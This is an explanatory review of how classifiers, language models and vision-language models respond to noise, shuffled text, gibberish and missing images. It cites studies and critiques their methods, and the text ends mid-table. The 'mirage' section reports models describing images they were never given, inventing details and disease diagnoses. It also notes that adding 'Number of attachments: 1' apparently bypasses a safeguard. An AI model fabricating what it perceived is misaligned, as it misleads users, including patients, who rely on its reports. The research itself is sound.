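Bayes' rule gives the probability of class *y* after seeing input *x*:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(x\mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

Suppose static *x* is equally likely whichever class *y* is correct. Then *P*(*x* | *y*) is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*). If three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the examples, their probabilities given static are also 70%, 20% and 10%.

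Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, favours the same answer. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Consider a network that ignores its input and always gives the classes probabilities *q*ₖ. If their true frequencies are *p*ₖ, its average loss is

$$L(q)=-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k+\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

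The last sum is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the best constant prediction is the class frequencies. In the example, this gives a loss of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 for a uniform guess. Giving the most common class 98% and the others 1% each would give a loss of 1.40, so being more confident than the frequencies support increases the loss.

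A classifier that falls back on this constant gives every image of static the most common label with 70% confidence. That confidence is right if the image must belong to one of the classes, but badly wrong if it could belong to none of them. With a thousand equally common classes, the constant gives each one only 0.1%, so if such a classifier labels static confidently, the constant doesn't explain why.

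CLIP has a different best constant response because it is trained to match each picture with its own caption from a large batch. If a picture is uninformative, every caption in the batch is equally likely to be the right one, so the best constant response favours none of them, even if a tenth of the pictures show dogs. Falling back on that response would therefore not make CLIP's output favour dogs.

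Static is rarely quite uninformative to a trained network, because some images resemble one learned template slightly more than another. For classes *a* and *b*,

$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+\ln\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every image, and the second varies with chance resemblances. Averaging the noise images that a network assigns to each class makes the second term visible. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, the template for telling two digits apart became fainter as the images contained less of a real digit, but it was still recognisable when they contained none. A learned prior therefore includes what each class looks like as well as how common it is.

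### Evidence that networks move towards the average

These derivations give the best constant, but they don't show that networks use it on unfamiliar inputs, because training only tests a network on the training distribution. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. The experiments used convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for the reviews.

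For each set of unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the higher the set's OOD score. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the best constant. For instance, a network trained on photographs of objects became less certain about drawings of them.

Results from classifiers alone could have a simpler explanation, since any network whose outputs shrink towards zero gives more even probabilities. Kang and colleagues therefore also tested networks that predict a number together with their uncertainty about it. The best constant prediction for these networks has a high uncertainty, because it must cover every training example. The predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, which shrinking outputs would not explain.

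To find the mechanism, the researchers examined networks trained on digits and photographs. Each layer computes *σ*(**W**φ + **b**), where φ is the vector it receives, **W** is its weights, **b** is a learned constant called the bias vector, and *σ* is the activation function. On unfamiliar inputs, less of φ lay in the directions that **W** responds to most strongly, so **W**φ shrank, and it shrank more in later layers. Because **b** stayed the same, it made up more of the result. When they removed the input's contribution at a late layer and let only the constants pass through, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

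If a single-layer classifier has biases of ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1, its output is exactly 70%, 20% and 10% when its input shrinks to zero. A deep network's biases may not combine in this way. In a simplified two-class setting, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias depends on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the class frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the rest.

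The same pattern appeared in networks with layer normalisation. This fits the earlier point about direction, since normalisation restores the vector's length but does not turn it towards what the weights respond to.

There were exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits deliberately to mislead a network, its internal responses became larger and its predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from a face, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the average, but scattering random bright and dark pixels over them also moved the estimates away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They didn't test this, but it is a plausible case of noise activating a specific learned feature.

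The evidence for text is also weaker than the number of datasets suggests. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone may have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

In an earlier result that seems to show the opposite, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with near certainty. The method started from random images, changed them at random, and kept a new version whenever it scored higher for some class than any previous image had. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds.

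AlexNet, with its thousand categories, was much harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. A second method, which built images from regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained features typical of their category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

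The search for dogs and cats was among the least successful. As one possible explanation, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an image has to score high for one breed and low for all similar ones. A network can therefore respond strongly to dog-like patterns without being confident about any one breed.

They also tested the patterned images evolved for one network on another with the same architecture but different starting weights. The two networks gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6%. The networks had learned many of the same cues, while the extreme confidence depended more on details of the network used in the search.

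Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that high confidence can arise without any search. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Take an input **x** and multiply it by a growing number *α*. Eventually *α***x** stays in one region, where the score for class *k* is *α***v**ₖ·**x** + *a*ₖ. Softmax, the usual final step, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

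$$P(k)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{-\alpha(\mathbf{v}_k-\mathbf{v}_j)\cdot\mathbf{x}-(a_k-a_j)}}.$$

If no two classes have identical weights in that region, then for almost every **x**, one class has the largest **v**ₖ·**x**. That class's lead over the others grows in proportion to *α*, so its probability approaches 1.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured average confidence on noise within the normal range. They made the noise from random pixels or shuffled pixels of training images, then blurred it and restored the contrast. To make the optimised noise, they adjusted each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 to raise the network's confidence.

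| Training images | Classes | Confidence on ordinary test images | On random noise | On optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99% | 46% | 100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 98% | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 95% | 83% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 75% | 61% | 100% |

Networks were less confident on random noise than on ordinary images, as expected if they moved towards the constant, but most didn't move far. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so the best constant has a confidence of 10%, but the network averaged 83% on noise. It was less confident on unfamiliar photographs, averaging 76% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on pictures of classrooms. If distance from the training data alone determined how close a prediction came to the constant, noise should have produced the lowest confidence of the three. Kang and colleagues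 acknowledge that they can't yet say when, or how strongly, networks move towards the constant.

### When each result applies

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks diverge under some conditions and settle on a constant under others. A network with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded numerical output tends to diverge. For example, a ReLU network that has learned *x*² between −3 and 3 continues in a straight line above that range, with a slope of about 6. At *x* = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as *x* increases. Networks with many inputs, normalised activations and probabilities as outputs tend towards the best constant prediction. Rocha and colleagues consider this case more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible answer attracts less suspicion than an absurd one.

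This division explains a good deal, but limiting a classifier's outputs is not enough to prevent high confidence. Probabilities can't exceed 1, yet the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about classifiers whose probabilities approach 1. Normalisation can also limit the scores, but a class that scores only 10 higher than each of nine others still gets a probability of 99.96%. A prediction approaches the constant only if the input contributes little to the scores, which depends on how well the input matches what later layers respond to.

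Random noise and an optimised image differ greatly in this respect. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of *d* pixel values, and suppose every pixel can go up or down by the same amount *ε*. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically move the score by *ε*‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the vector of weights. An optimised change gives every pixel the sign that raises the score. If the weights follow a bell curve, it moves the score further by a factor of about

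$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}.$$

This is 44 for CIFAR's 3,072 pixel values and about 310 for the 150,528 in CLIP's images. Deep networks are only approximately linear over small changes, but the calculation shows why an image can still look like noise when a network labels it with near certainty. In a random draw, the small changes would almost never all push the network's output in the same direction. Fooling images are therefore weak evidence of how a network typically responds to static.

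The table sets out how the type of input affects the result.

| Input | Response in later layers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image with few learned cues | Weaker than usual | Closer to the best constant |
| Noise that resembles a learned cue, such as wrinkles | Stronger than usual | Moves towards what that cue suggests |
| Image altered to mislead the network | Stronger than usual | Confident, often in a wrong answer |
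| Image scaled up without limit, in a ReLU network without normalisation | Grows without limit | Confidence approaches 100% |

### An objective that always demands an answer

A standard classifier has to divide 100% of its probability among the classes on its list. In terms of Bayes' rule, "none of these" has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Suppose instead that it had a prior of 1%, and that a given image of static were a million times more likely if the image is meaningless than if it shows one of the classes. The probability of "none of these" would then rise to about 99.99%. But a network can learn to give this answer only if its objective includes it and training provides occasions to use it, which ordinary training rarely does for kinds of input missing from the training data.

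Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and changed the objective to reward equal class probabilities on them. Confidence on new noise of the same kind fell to 10% for the networks with ten classes and to 1% for the one with a hundred, while errors on ordinary images hardly changed. The architecture was the same, so it had not made high confidence on noise unavoidable. However, the training did not lower the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100, which stayed at 76%.

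A training objective can also make abstaining the best constant output. Kang and colleagues (2023) gave image networks a task with a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 from always abstaining. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as photographs became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never abstained and received much lower rewards on unfamiliar images. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the standard classifiers were never trained on examples where abstaining was the right answer.

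*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to Llama 2 7B, a language model. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a narrower task, and some of the training questions concern things the model doesn't know. The researchers suggest that the model learns the single "blind guess" that works best across those questions, then gives it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. In one version of a multiple-choice exam, they made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question, but spread the correct answers to familiar questions evenly over A to D. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C.

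The next experiment kept the same questions and changed only the reward. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned an average of −1.75. When abstaining also earned −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained. This is good evidence that the objective determines what the model falls back on, although the inputs were ordinary exam questions with real answers the model didn't know, rather than noise.

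A model's fallback can reflect one part of its training rather than an average over everything it has learned. Llama's fallback reflected the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, which were a small and unusual part of its training. To predict a model's answer to a meaningless input, one would need to know which training examples the model treats as similar to that input, and what training rewarded on those examples.

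### From an average answer to specific features

None of this directly predicts that features for dogs and bookshelves will appear in CLIP's middle layers when it processes static. The best constant is the same output for every input, so if CLIP simply moved towards it, different images of static should produce nearly the same vectors in the later layers. Separate features would then have little variation to describe.

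An SAE could still split the small remaining differences among thousands of directions, and researchers could name some of those directions by looking at the photographs that activate them. If this explanation is right, the dog feature should be weak on static and have little effect on CLIP's output.

The age estimates suggest another possibility, that some of the static matches a cue CLIP learned from photographs, such as a fine texture shared with fur, and activates the corresponding feature at close to its normal strength. That would be a stronger case of a learned prior giving structure to noise, and it could affect the output.

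Movement towards the average is also compatible with the higher feature counts for shuffled text, because a vector can have more active features while later layers respond to it less. The dictionary explanation of the higher counts would fit if shuffling moves a language model's vectors out of the directions that the next layer uses most, as unfamiliar images did in the classifiers. But it is a guess that this happens in Pythia.

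Researchers could measure how much CLIP's vectors vary across images of static at each layer, and compare this with the variation across photographs. They could also compare a feature's strength on static with its strength on the photographs used to name it. If the variation across static shrinks with depth and the dog feature is hundreds of times weaker on static, the SAE is probably picking up small remaining differences between the vectors. If the feature is about as strong on static as on photographs of dogs, the static has activated something CLIP learned, and moving towards an average answer can't explain it.

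## Language models given scrambled or meaningless text

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups found that text classifiers often kept their answers, and most of their confidence, after researchers shuffled the words or deleted most of them. Newer language models can often write out what a scrambled text originally said. A specific answer to a garbled text may therefore reflect meaning that survived the garbling or meaning that the model supplied. Comparing the answer with the original text helps distinguish the two.

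### Deleting words until one or two remain

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from inputs one at a time for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. At each step they deleted the least important word, meaning the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence in that answer the least. They also tried several deletions at each step to find the shortest input that kept the answer unchanged.

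In one example, a passage explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The shortened questions about a passage or a picture had an average of 2.3 words left, and the shortened sentences in a task about whether one sentence follows from another had 1.5. The models' confidence fell slightly on the two text tasks and rose on the picture questions. People did much worse with the shortened inputs, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%.

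The model's answer never changed because the method allowed only deletions that preserved it. Like the evolved images that fooled AlexNet, these inputs came from a search, so they don't show how a model responds to a random fragment of text.

The passage or picture also stayed intact, so the model could still draw on it. Another passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, trained before the Super Bowl. Without the word "Broncos", the question about where the team practised has no single answer, but the model still chose the Broncos' site with a confidence of about 0.9. Its confidence was just as high for "Where did practice Super?" and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only when "Where" was removed. The model seems to have needed little more from the question than a word showing that the answer was a place.

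### Word salad

In some of their tests for *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) kept all the words and scrambled only their order. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned for several tasks. In one of these, natural language inference, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

One premise was "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions." The hypothesis was "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." RoBERTa correctly chose entailment, with a probability of 0.99. Gupta and colleagues then put the words of the hypothesis in alphabetical order, which gave "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa chose entailment again, with a probability of 0.97.

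The table shows how often the label stayed the same after the words were randomly shuffled. The confidence figures are averages over all nine ways of garbling the text, some of which deleted or replaced words.

| Task | Same label after shuffling | If the new label were random | Average confidence on garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 79% | 33% | 95% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 88% | 50% | 99% |
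| Whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 85% | 50% | 99% |

RoBERTa's answers on shuffled MNLI pairs still depended on the words. If it had made the best constant prediction, it would have given every shuffled pair the same label, matching its original answers only about a third of the time.

Crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences to be meaningless. Other workers tried to reconstruct and label garbled MNLI pairs, and were right 35% of the time, compared with 77% for the originals. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that models make sense of inputs that people can't. But the labeling test mixed all nine kinds of garbling, including one that reduced a sentence to a single word, so it doesn't compare people with RoBERTa on shuffled sentences alone.

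In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled both sentences of each pair in 100 different ways, never leaving a word in its original position. Their best-known result is that 98.7% of the MNLI pairs had at least one order that a larger RoBERTa labelled correctly. That figure is almost uninformative. Someone guessing at random among three labels would get all 100 wrong with a probability of

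$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100}\approx 2.5\times10^{-18},$$

and so would score practically 100% on the same measure.

A more useful figure is 71%, the share of shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly when it had also labelled the original pair correctly. A model that ignored word order would score 100% here, so RoBERTa used order to some extent. InferSent, an older non-transformer network, scored 84%. Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. However, the researchers had picked only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, which makes the gap between the experts and the model look larger than it is.

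### Why shuffling removed so little

If a task depends mainly on which words occur together, shuffling them removes little that a model needs. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this by training new copies of RoBERTa to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within every sentence. They then fine-tuned each copy on unshuffled examples of the test tasks.

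The copies trained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 percentage points lower, on average, than a copy trained on normal text. Another copy, trained on words drawn at random according to how common they are, scored 18 points lower than the normal one. Shuffled sentences still contain information about which words occur together, while the random text does not, so this information accounted for about four-fifths of the 18-point gap.

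The shuffled training did damage the model's grammar. Its accuracy at choosing between singular and plural verbs fell from 91% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The same model still did nearly as well on the standard tasks, which suggests those tasks needed little grammar. Similarly, when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled film reviews, it classified normal reviews with 92% accuracy, compared with 94% after ordinary fine-tuning.

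In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) objected that the shuffled training text still contained traces of word order. The words were shuffled before RoBERTa split rare ones into smaller pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also end up side by side again by chance. Using the shuffled model's activations, a simple classifier trained on 2,000 examples correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 66% of the time, compared with 82% for the normal model and 50% for a model with no information about position.

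They also chose harder tasks, including one that asks who "he" and "him" are in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Swapping Sid and Mark changes the answer but keeps the same words. Training on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend more on context, including this one, compared with 1.75 points on two others. The explanation that word order hardly matters therefore works well for the benchmarks of the time, but it doesn't extend to language in general.

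### Telling recovery from imposition

How much anyone can recover from a shuffled sentence depends on how far the words determine their order. A text's information content, or entropy *H*, splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{text})=H(\text{words})+H(\text{order}\mid\text{words}).$$

Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders. If all of them were equally likely, the order would carry about 22 bits of information. But most orders aren't sentences. If only four were plausible, and those four were equally likely, the order would carry 2 bits. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes that the unordered tokens of a text carry almost as much information as the ordered sequence.

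A small loss can still be the part that matters. In the sentence about Sid and Mark, shuffling may remove just one bit, the one that shows who was explaining the theory to whom. For a scrambled input *s*, no model can expect to be right more often than

$$\max_y P(y\mid s),$$

the probability of the most likely answer given what is left. With Sid and Mark shuffled, that is about 50%. A model that recovers what it can should give each name a probability of about one half. If it is 95% confident in one of them, it has imposed a meaning, even in the half of cases where it happens to be right.

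By this standard, RoBERTa was doing both. Its labels for shuffled pairs agreed with the originals far more often than chance would predict, so it recovered some information. But on MNLI, its average confidence fell only from 98% for normal sentences to about 95% for alphabetical ones, while about a fifth of its labels changed. Shuffling removed more evidence than the small drop in confidence reflected.

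### Scrambled letters and nonsense words

Researchers can ask newer models for the original text, which makes recovery easier to check. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested this on news questions with the letters of every word scrambled. GPT-4 undid about 96% of the scrambling, GPT-3.5-turbo 73%, and the open model Falcon-180B only 13%. This is plainly recovery, because the output matches a text that the model wasn't shown.

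Two later studies point to different cues that models use to read scrambled words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models rely mainly on the word's letters, and that removing the surrounding context makes little difference. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) emphasises context, which BERT uses to separate words that look the same once scrambled, such as "form" and "from", but it also finds that such ambiguity is rare. These results can both be right, because a model will seldom need context if the letters of most scrambled words fit only one real word.

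*Word Form Matters* finds that models reconstruct meaning less accurately as scrambling increases. Typos also lowered the exam scores of Llama and the two OpenAI models discussed earlier.

A model can't recover the original words from nonsense words by rearranging letters. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in texts with made-up strings. In their example, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Readers of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" can similarly tell from the position of "wabe" that it is a noun, though they can't know what a wabe is.

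Grammar alone can't explain the chair in the model's translation. It shows only that someone did something to a thing of some kind, which fits "He kicked a red ball" equally well. To recover the chair, the model would need further evidence, such as the surrounding text or a memory of the original. One could test this by removing the surrounding sentences. If the translation stayed fluent but stopped matching the original, the model would be recovering the grammar from the text and making up the specific objects.

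Some strings that look like gibberish to people still carry meaning for language models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a computer search to find garbled strings that models treat as equivalent to normal instructions. The researchers fine-tuned three models on these strings, paired with good responses, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on the normal instructions. The models trained on garbled instructions did about as well as the copies, winning 47–52% of the comparisons. According to the study, models ignore the irrelevant tokens and piece the meaning together from the rest.

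The search selected strings for the meaning they conveyed to a model, so this is weak evidence about random gibberish. Equal scores also don't prove that the models understood the strings during fine-tuning, since a model can learn a lot about style from the responses alone.

### Input with nothing to recover

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues asked a model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" and it answered "France". The string has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?", so the researchers suggest that the model had learned to link that grammatical pattern with questions about countries.

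Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts expressed in fixed grammatical patterns, then replaced the words around the names. When the new words were opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the models still gave the answer they had learned at least 90% of the time. When the new words were random but of the same grammatical types, the models gave it only 13–24% of the time. A familiar pattern was therefore usually not enough on its own to produce the answer, and the models were much more likely to give it when the altered question was still a fluent sentence.

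Gibberish can also affect a model when the question itself is clear. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) studied system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. They mostly used readable prompts unrelated to the task, but in one experiment they asked a model to write prompts made largely of digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants. Each prompt contained just enough English to specify the format of the answer. They scored many candidates and selected the ones that worked best.

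The table shows results on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compares these prompts with the best of seven standard ones, such as an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Best standard prompt | Readable but irrelevant prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 37% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 32% | 29% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34% | 33% | 36% |
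| Qwen3.5-27B | 41% | 54% | 55% |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that gibberish raises accuracy at least as much as readable irrelevant prompts do, but this is true only of the two larger models, not the two smaller ones. They also report that the best standard prompt scored 29% with Llama and 26% with OLMo, although their main results include higher scores for standard prompts with both models. The scores are consistent with a test of only 90 questions, for which the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so only the gain for Qwen3.5-27B stands out.

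That gain may have little to do with the gibberish. Under the standard prompts, the same model scored between 47% and 83% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that should be easy for it. Something other than ability probably lowered its scores, such as answers that ran too long or came in the wrong format. A prompt that specified the format could have raised the scores whatever else it contained. Testing the same formatting instruction without the gibberish would help show whether the gibberish had any effect.

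The gibberish was much worse at conveying a particular instruction. When the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, a direct command worked 92% of the time, the best readable but irrelevant prompts worked almost always, and the best gibberish worked 57% of the time. This fits the idea that gibberish can disturb how a model answers but has little content for it to follow.

Because every prompt included a real question, the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to gibberish alone. For a chat model, the obvious measure is how often it asks what the user wants and how often it invents a task. The same model should also get an empty message, since its response to a random string might just be how it usually opens a conversation.

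Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Refuses to Dream*, gave random strings to three image generators, which, like language models, take text as input. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced unrelated photographs, including a container ship and a robotic bee. Gemini 3 Pro Image usually wrote the string into a scene where such a string might appear. It put nine-digit numbers on brass plates, keys and other old metal objects, and long strings of characters on glowing computer screens. These are a blogger's informal experiments with a few samples, but they suggest that the scene Gemini defaulted to depended on the kind of string.

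Gonzalez once asked Gemini to let a random number, 931360149, inspire it. Gemini returned no picture and explained that the number was a computer timestamp for 7 July 1999. That is correct, but such timestamps count the seconds since the start of 1970, so every nine-digit number corresponds to a moment between 1973 and 2001. Gemini interpreted another number, 186561909, as the years 1865 and 1909, and drew a genealogist's office with a family portrait. Checking the date would confirm the first interpretation, even though neither number had an original meaning.

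## Vision-language models asked about blank or missing images

A question about a picture gives a model much more information than a random string does, even when the picture is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models usually answered as if an image were there.

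Asadi and colleagues distinguish these mirage responses from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds invented details to a real task, such as a false citation in an essay. In a mirage response, the model does the whole task as if it had an input that doesn't exist. Its answer can still be correct, because it may be able to infer the answer from the question.

### The mirage rate

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include brain scans, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent each question with no picture and no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged the responses, flagging any that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Everything else counted as a mirage:

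$$\text{mirage rate}=\left(1-\frac{\text{flagged responses}}{\text{all responses}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. They gave mirage responses more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. Some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors.

The judge didn't check whether a response described an image, so a general answer that ignored the picture would also count as a mirage. To limit this, the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions, such as one about the phase of the moon. The rates for single categories are also rough. For a category of ten questions with a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all 200 questions.

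Instructions made a large difference. When told to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in tests of such models, most models gave mirage responses 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, so a model that follows it literally has to describe some.

Most of these tests used the developers' APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model. In the chat products, the models pointed out the missing image more often. But when the line "Number of attachments: 1" was added, they answered as if they had an image about as often in the chat products as through the APIs, where the line also raised the rate sharply. Asadi and colleagues think the line disables a safeguard. It may also simply mislead the model into proceeding as if the upload had worked. Something similar could happen in real use if an upload fails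 but the software still reports an attachment.

### What the models invent

The invented details are often very specific. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and identified the plate as Texan. It reported exactly 98 people in a crowd, and transcribed a handwritten note as "Remember to check the expiration date of the milk before drinking it." When asked to name a chemical structure, it worked through four steps of the naming rules for a molecule that was not shown.

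Models gave different answers to the same question. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle, each citing textbook features of the tissue it named. Asked to name an object in the sky, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish, but with less reasoning it answered Chinese.

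The question determines what kind of thing the answer must describe, and the learned prior supplies a typical example. A description of Mars includes its reddish colour and polar ice cap, and one of Saturn includes its rings. Networks that predict numbers give averages on unfamiliar inputs, but a language model samples text from a probability distribution, so it returns one specific case even if many others were about as likely. To see the distribution, one has to ask the same question many times.

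### A leaning towards disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of medical image without providing any images: chest X-rays, brain scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), pathology slides and photographs of moles. For each kind, they asked the model 200 times to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. The model named a disease much more often than it either answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, though each of those was among the most common individual results. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Replies that pointed out the missing image counted as no diagnosis.

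With 200 runs, the standard error on any diagnosis's share is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The wording of the prompts is a bigger concern. In every prompt, the researchers said that there was one attachment, which raises the mirage rate, and asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests there is something to diagnose. When they asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it described a normal X-ray. That is a single answer from another model, but it shows that mirage responses don't always contain disease.

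The leaning could also come from which images people write about. Textbooks, case reports and online discussions use medical images mostly to show that something is wrong. Suppose 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, and that people describe each abnormal one ten times as often as each normal one. The share of descriptions that mention an abnormality is then

$$\frac{0.2\times10}{0.2\times10+0.8\times1}\approx 71\%.$$

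A model that reproduced these descriptions perfectly would invent disease in 71% of its answers, even if it had no tendency towards alarm. Asadi and colleagues instead describe a skew towards alarming interpretations under uncertainty. Later training might produce such a skew if the people or programs rating answers penalised a missed heart attack more than a false alarm. The experiment by Asadi and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

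Researchers could test the first explanation on a model with public training data by counting how often each diagnosis appears with each kind of image and comparing the counts with the diagnoses in 200 invented answers. A stronger test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on X-ray reports drawn from the same set, varying the proportion of normal ones. If the invented diagnoses followed the proportions, the data would explain the leaning. Comparing a model before and after its training on human preferences would test the second explanation. Tests of either explanation should use a neutral prompt, such as one that describes a routine X-ray for a job application and asks whether it is normal.

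The right comparison also depends on the kind of image. Doctors usually take tissue samples because they suspect disease, so a high rate of disease among invented pathology slides might match real practice. A high rate of heart attacks among invented ECGs is harder to justify this way.

### How much accuracy survives without images

To find out how far benchmark scores depend on pictures, Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding with all the images or video removed. They define the mirage score as

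$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times100\%.$$

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, without seeing the images. With the images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score is 43.8/61.5, or 71%. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

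These scores include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. On a balanced yes-or-no test, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it had learned nothing from the questions. If *a* is the accuracy without images, *b* the accuracy with them and *c* the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer measure is (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM (a test of expert medical knowledge) offer five options per question, and MMMU-Pro (which covers 30 academic subjects) offers four, so the last column of the table uses guessing rates of 20% for the first two and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

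| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
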